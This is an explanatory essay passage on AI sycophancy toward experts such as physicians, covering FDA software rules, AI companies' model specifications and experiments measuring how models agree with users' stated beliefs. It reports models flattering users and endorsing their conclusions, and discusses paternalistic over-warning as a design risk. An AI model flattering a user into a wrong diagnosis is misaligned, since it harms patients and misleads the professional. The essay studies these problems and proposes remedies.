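2. It works with medical information such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
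3. It offers recommendations without replacing or directing the professional's judgment.
4. It lets her review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the program.

The FDA excludes urgent decisions because the professional probably wouldn't have time for that review. For example, it doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It would enforce them if the same program predicted an event in the next 24 hours. The agency also warns that automation bias can lead clinicians to rely too much on software, especially when time is short, according to JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*.

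The exemption therefore depends on whether the professional can check the advice, and a licence is only a rough guide to that. FDA's definition of a health professional includes dentists, pharmacists, social workers and speech therapists, whether or not their training covers the question. The rule also depends on whom the maker intends the program for, so it doesn't distinguish a physician treating a patient from one treating herself. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that clinicians don't always review AI output effectively or consistently, and may scrutinise it less when it supports what they already suspect. Seeing the AI's reasons didn't solve this problem in the ear infection study.

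American courts limit a manufacturer's duty to warn of dangers in two related ways. Under the *learned intermediary* doctrine, a drug company usually meets its duty by warning the prescribing doctor rather than the patient, because the doctor can weigh the risks for that patient. Under the *sophisticated user* doctrine, a manufacturer needn't warn trained users about dangers that people in their trade should already know. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), the California Supreme Court ruled against a certified air-conditioning technician who argued that a manufacturer should have warned him that heating a refrigerant could produce a toxic gas. The court based its decision on what technicians with his training should have known, regardless of what he knew.

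Both doctrines concern general warnings about a product. A court might decide that a lawyer should know by now that chatbots invent cases, though the lawyer Steven Schwartz did not know this in 2023. But a physician who knows that chatbots flatter people still doesn't know whether a chatbot that agrees with her diagnosis of reflux is endorsing a mistake. If she is asking about her own chest pain, there is also no intermediary between the chatbot and the patient.

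### What AI companies tell their models

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. Some of the Spec's rules are fixed, while others are guidelines that a model can set aside if the context suggests it should. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI explains that it wanted as many instructions as possible to be guidelines, to avoid being paternalistic.

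A user's occupation can affect what the model explains. In one example from the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a shop owner asks about common shoplifting methods so that she can look out for them, and the model should help. It should refuse someone who wants tips for getting away with shoplifting. But it should withhold a precise recipe for methamphetamine whatever the context. The model should also be careful about assuming that a user has skills she needs to stay safe. If she asks how to operate a chainsaw and hasn't mentioned any experience, the model should treat her as a beginner.

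The rules on agreement make no similar allowance for occupation. The model "shouldn't just say 'yes' to everything" and may politely push back against requests that would harm the user's interests, while respecting their final decision. Another rule, which no user can override, forbids the model from encouraging delusions or mania. It should acknowledge the person's feelings without endorsing an unfounded belief. An August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

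Anthropic takes a similar approach in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. Under the constitution, Claude can give more latitude to someone asking about maximum doses of a medicine if there is good evidence that she is a doctor, but it should remember that people sometimes pose as doctors to get around restrictions. Claude should also not flatter users or be sycophantic.

A written rule doesn't guarantee the behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that the sycophantic April 2025 update to GPT-4o went against OpenAI's own specification.

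In October 2025, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, argued for relaxing safeguards for adults in general, not specifically for experts. He announced that OpenAI would loosen restrictions it had introduced over mental health concerns, because it now had better tools for the serious cases, and would "treat adult users like adults". Users in a mental health crisis would still be treated differently. He had written that August that treating people as adults would sometimes mean pushing back on them.

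Such a policy works only if the model can tell who is in a crisis. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If professionals had the same rate, exempting a million of them would include about 700 such users in a given week. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that the company's changes cut the rate of unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80% across several mental health topics, which would leave 20 to 35% of the earlier failures.

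### Why a credential matters more for some safeguards

A licence says something useful about whether it's safe to give someone sensitive information. It says much less about whether a model should agree with her:

| | Restriction on information | Validation safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| What it is meant to prevent | Someone using the details to cause harm | The model endorsing a false belief |
| What the model needs to know | Who is asking, and why | Whether the belief is true and the user's judgment is sound |
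| What a verified licence shows | She probably has a legitimate use for the details | She makes fewer mistakes than most people in her field |
| What it leaves open | Whether she means harm, including to herself | Whether this belief is one of her mistakes, and whether she is ill |

A company should usually verify a credential before lifting a restriction on information. Suppose 10,000 people ask for restricted details about a drug, and that 500 are pharmacists and ten others want to hurt someone. If those ten all claim to be pharmacists and nobody else lies, about 2% of the people who say they are pharmacists are dangerous, compared with 0.1% of everyone who asked. Entering a licence number proves little, because the identification numbers of American doctors are public. A hospital that provides a chatbot through its staff accounts knows much more about who is using it.

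Verifying a user's expertise helps less when an AI is deciding whether to agree with her. If hospital records show that she is a cardiologist, her opinion about a patient's heart deserves extra weight as evidence, but the records can't show whether she is right about this patient or how much she slept last night. They also aren't evidence of her judgment on unrelated subjects, such as her pension.

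A claimed credential is often enough reason for a model to give a more technical answer. A layperson who says she is a physician may be confused by the medical terms in the reply, but she can ask for a simpler one. The claim becomes dangerous when it also makes the model more likely to give in to the user, as it did in several of the medical experiments described earlier.

### What are the arguments for relaxing validation safeguards?

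Experts make fewer mistakes in their own field, and they are better at rejecting an AI's wrong answer when it conflicts with their own. That is a good reason to drop some routine warnings. A cardiologist asking about a patient doesn't need to read that chest pain can be serious or that she should consult a doctor. But skill at rejecting wrong answers doesn't protect her when the AI agrees with something she mistakenly believes.

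Unnecessary warnings also waste time, and people who see too many stop reading them. Van der Sijs and colleagues found in a 2006 review that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of the drug safety alerts in their prescribing systems. Many of those alerts were probably irrelevant, but a clinician who dismisses alerts by habit will dismiss some important ones too.

Constant challenges could even make experts less accurate, because most of the beliefs a model would be challenging are correct. Suppose a chatbot questions everything a user believes. As in an earlier example, people keep 90% of their mistakes when the chatbot agrees and 50% when it challenges them, so challenging corrects an extra 40%. Suppose it also makes them abandon 5% of their correct beliefs. For 1,000 beliefs each:

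| | Physician (wrong 10% of the time) | Layperson (wrong 40% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra mistakes corrected | 40 | 160 |
| Correct beliefs abandoned | 45 | 30 |
| Net change in correct beliefs | −5 | +130 |

More generally, if *p* is the share of beliefs that are wrong and *r* is the share of those that a challenge corrects, challenging everything does net harm once the share of correct beliefs it dislodges exceeds

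*pr* / (1 − *p*)

That limit is 4.4% for the physician and 27% for the layperson. These figures are assumptions, but they are the strongest argument for treating experts differently, because a chatbot that doubts everyone equally could help laypeople but harm physicians.

However, the calculation counts every mistake as equally serious. Sending a heart attack patient home is far worse than ordering an unnecessary blood test, so it can be worth questioning many correct diagnoses of reflux to catch one wrong one. The calculation also assumes a chatbot that challenges every belief, whereas an honest chatbot would challenge a belief only when the evidence against it was strong. A company can therefore show an expert fewer warnings without letting the model agree with her on weaker evidence.

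The remaining argument is about paternalism, which means overriding someone's choices for her own good. A chatbot is paternalistic if it refuses to discuss a risky plan or keeps raising a concern the user has already answered. This can interfere with professional work. A psychiatrist may want to explore how a delusion looks to the patient, and a physicist may want to develop a theory that is probably wrong to see where it fails. A model should be able to help both of them without treating the conversation as a sign that they are unwell.

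An expert who is warned by a model that she is probably wrong is still free to ignore the warning. If the warning is left out because she would prefer agreement, she has less information for her decision, and it's hard to see how that respects her autonomy. The objection to paternalism is also weaker when the mistake would harm someone else, such as a patient with chest pain who never agreed to let a chatbot flatter his doctor.

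A user might knowingly ask for encouragement, which seems harmless if she is drafting a novel. Advance consent works less well when she is discussing her own mind. For example, a psychiatrist who turns off a safeguard while she is well may later become manic and see no reason to turn it back on.

### Asking instead of telling

A company that wants to keep its standards for agreement without adding warnings could rephrase the user's question before it reaches the model. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ask Don't Tell* with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable topics in medicine, mental health, relationships and hobbies, then turned each into statements of increasing certainty. For example, "Is al dente pasta preferable to soft pasta?" became a plain statement, then one the user believed, then one the user was convinced of.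 Two language models scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

Replies to questions scored close to zero, while replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher. The scores rose with the user's certainty and were higher when the message was in the first person ("I believe") than when it described what "the user" believed.

Dubois and colleagues then tried to reduce sycophancy in replies to the statements. In one version, the model turned the statement into a question before answering it. In another, a separate model did the rewriting and passed only the question on, so the model that answered never saw the original statement. We can convert their estimates into the approximate odds of a higher sycophancy score, compared with no remedy:

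| Remedy | Odds of a higher score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.54 |
| Same model rewrites the statement, then answers | 0.38 |
| Separate model rewrites the statement | 0.19 |

Telling a model not to flatter can also go wrong. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested disputes in which the user was one of the parties. The instruction had little effect on a small Qwen model, which kept siding with the user, but it made GPT-4.1 side against the user. A model that reacted like GPT-4.1 would discount a professional's view because she was the one asking. Hiding from the model which side she is on avoids both problems.

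The results in *Ask Don't Tell* are encouraging, but they don't show that rewriting makes answers more accurate, because the topics had no clear right answers and the scoring covered things like flattery and going along with the user's preferences. A reply to a neutral question can hardly go along with a preference the user hasn't revealed, so some of the difference was inevitable. The experiment also didn't include professionals.

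Models are more likely to agree with a user who reveals her preferred answer, even if she ends with a question. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models yes-or-no questions about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. Each decision had two reasonable options, and Parikh tested both so that any bias toward one option cancelled out. On average, models answered yes to "Is Luna the better choice?" 48% of the time. When the user first wrote "I've settled on Luna", agreement rose by 24 percentage points, with increases in 105 of the 106 models.

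Many newer models did resist another kind of pressure. Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often with "Luna is the better choice, right?" than with the neutral question. But these models don't seem to resist flattery in general. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less often after "right?" but 48 points more often when the user had settled on the name. A company that tested only the "right?" wording might conclude that it had fixed the problem.

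Sounding unsure didn't help either. Agreement was 27 points higher with "maybe?" than with "right?", whereas in the experiment by Dubois and colleagues, more certain users got more sycophantic replies. Part of the 27-point gap may come from the meaning of "maybe", since a model can reasonably agree that either name might be better. Still, a physician can't count on a modest tone to get an honest answer. She would do better to leave her diagnosis out, because a question like "I've settled on reflux, is that right?" reveals it as clearly as a statement would.

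We can't use the 24 points to estimate how often a model would endorse a wrong diagnosis, because naming a cat is very different from diagnosing a patient, and agreeing with someone's choice of name isn't a mistake. The finding still matters because clinicians often write this way. They usually begin a request for a second opinion with the diagnosis they have already reached.

### Would people accept a more honest assistant?

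*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found that people thought less of an assistant that was harder to sway. The study compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits, remain respectful, and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. Two others were told to be sycophantic to different degrees, and the fourth had no special instructions.

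They first tested the assistants without human participants. All four knew about the same amount, but they differed enormously when a simulated user kept pressing a wrong answer:

| Assistant | Correct on exam questions, no pressure | Correct on factual questions after repeated challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| Ordinary | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% |
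| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% |

Then 200 Americans each discussed three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of the assistants. They rated the objective assistant lower than the ordinary one on five-point scales, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. They didn't rate either sycophantic assistant significantly higher than the ordinary one. A company might therefore lose some approval by making its model more independent, but wouldn't necessarily gain any by adding flattery.

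Users lost confidence in their opinion after 13.9% of discussions with the objective assistant, compared with 3.6% with the ordinary one. This loss of confidence could be a benefit or a harm, because the questions had no agreed answers. In a separate study of 198 people writing emails, those using the objective assistant added more to their drafts than those using the mildly sycophantic one, but the final emails were no better.

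Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so the ratings don't show that people prefer to be wrong. Their instructions changed the assistants' tone as well as how readily they agreed, and participants may have disliked the way the objective assistant disagreed with them. If so, a more polite tone could close much of the gap.

None of this research tested professionals in their own field. Physicians are used to colleagues questioning their diagnoses and might respect an assistant more for doing the same. Or they might resent a machine contradicting them on a subject they have studied for years. Either way, a hospital that chose its chatbot by staff ratings alone could end up with a less accurate one.

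### Technical depth without easier agreement

An assistant for experts could use technical language, skip basic explanations and cite the relevant research, while requiring as much evidence before agreeing with them as it would with anyone else. The physician would still record her diagnosis before seeing the assistant's, so that it doesn't influence her judgment. That record should stay hidden from the model until it has answered, because her diagnosis could otherwise affect its answer.

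The drawback is that the model can't use her opinion as evidence at first. She may have noticed that the patient looks grey, but she can give the model that observation without her conclusion. Once it has answered, she can share her diagnosis and use the model to look for the reason for any disagreement. The final answer can then use all the available information, and she still has the original answer as a second opinion.

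When a user has already stated her conclusion, the model can respond with questions before endorsing it. If a physician is assessing a man with apparent reflux, these might include whether the pain came on with exertion, whether it spreads to the arm or jaw, and whether anyone has repeated the electrocardiogram. Such questions are more useful to her than a general warning. They take little time if she knows the answers, and they reveal a gap in her assessment if she doesn't.

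The model could also present the strongest evidence against her view. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a similar idea in *Considering the Opposite* (1984). Students with strong opinions on the death penalty read studies for and against its deterrent effect. Telling them to be fair and unbiased did little. Their evaluations were much less one-sided when the researchers asked them to consider how they would have judged the same study if it had reached the opposite result. The students weren't experts, and they had to reconsider the evidence themselves, so the result may not apply to a physician who reads counterarguments written by a chatbot.

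A model that always argues against the user would be no more informative than one that always agrees. It could make a fluent case against a correct diagnosis, and she would soon learn to ignore its objections. In the number puzzle described earlier, examples chosen to contradict people's guesses helped them less than random ones did. The model should therefore also assess how strong the contrary evidence is and name the observation that would best distinguish the two possibilities. For reflux and a heart attack, that would be the blood test, which she might have to repeat after a few hours.

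When a doctor asks about her own health, the model could have a full technical discussion with her, but it should still urge her to see another clinician who can take her medical history again. If she is worried about privacy, the model could help her find a confidential health service for doctors instead of offering to take the clinician's place.

The medical profession already restricts doctors from treating themselves and their families, regardless of how expert they are. Under the American Medical Association's code of ethics, doctors generally shouldn't treat themselves or their immediate families, except in emergencies, when no other doctor is available, or for minor short-term problems. Britain's General Medical Council tells doctors to avoid prescribing for themselves wherever possible and to register with a GP outside their family.
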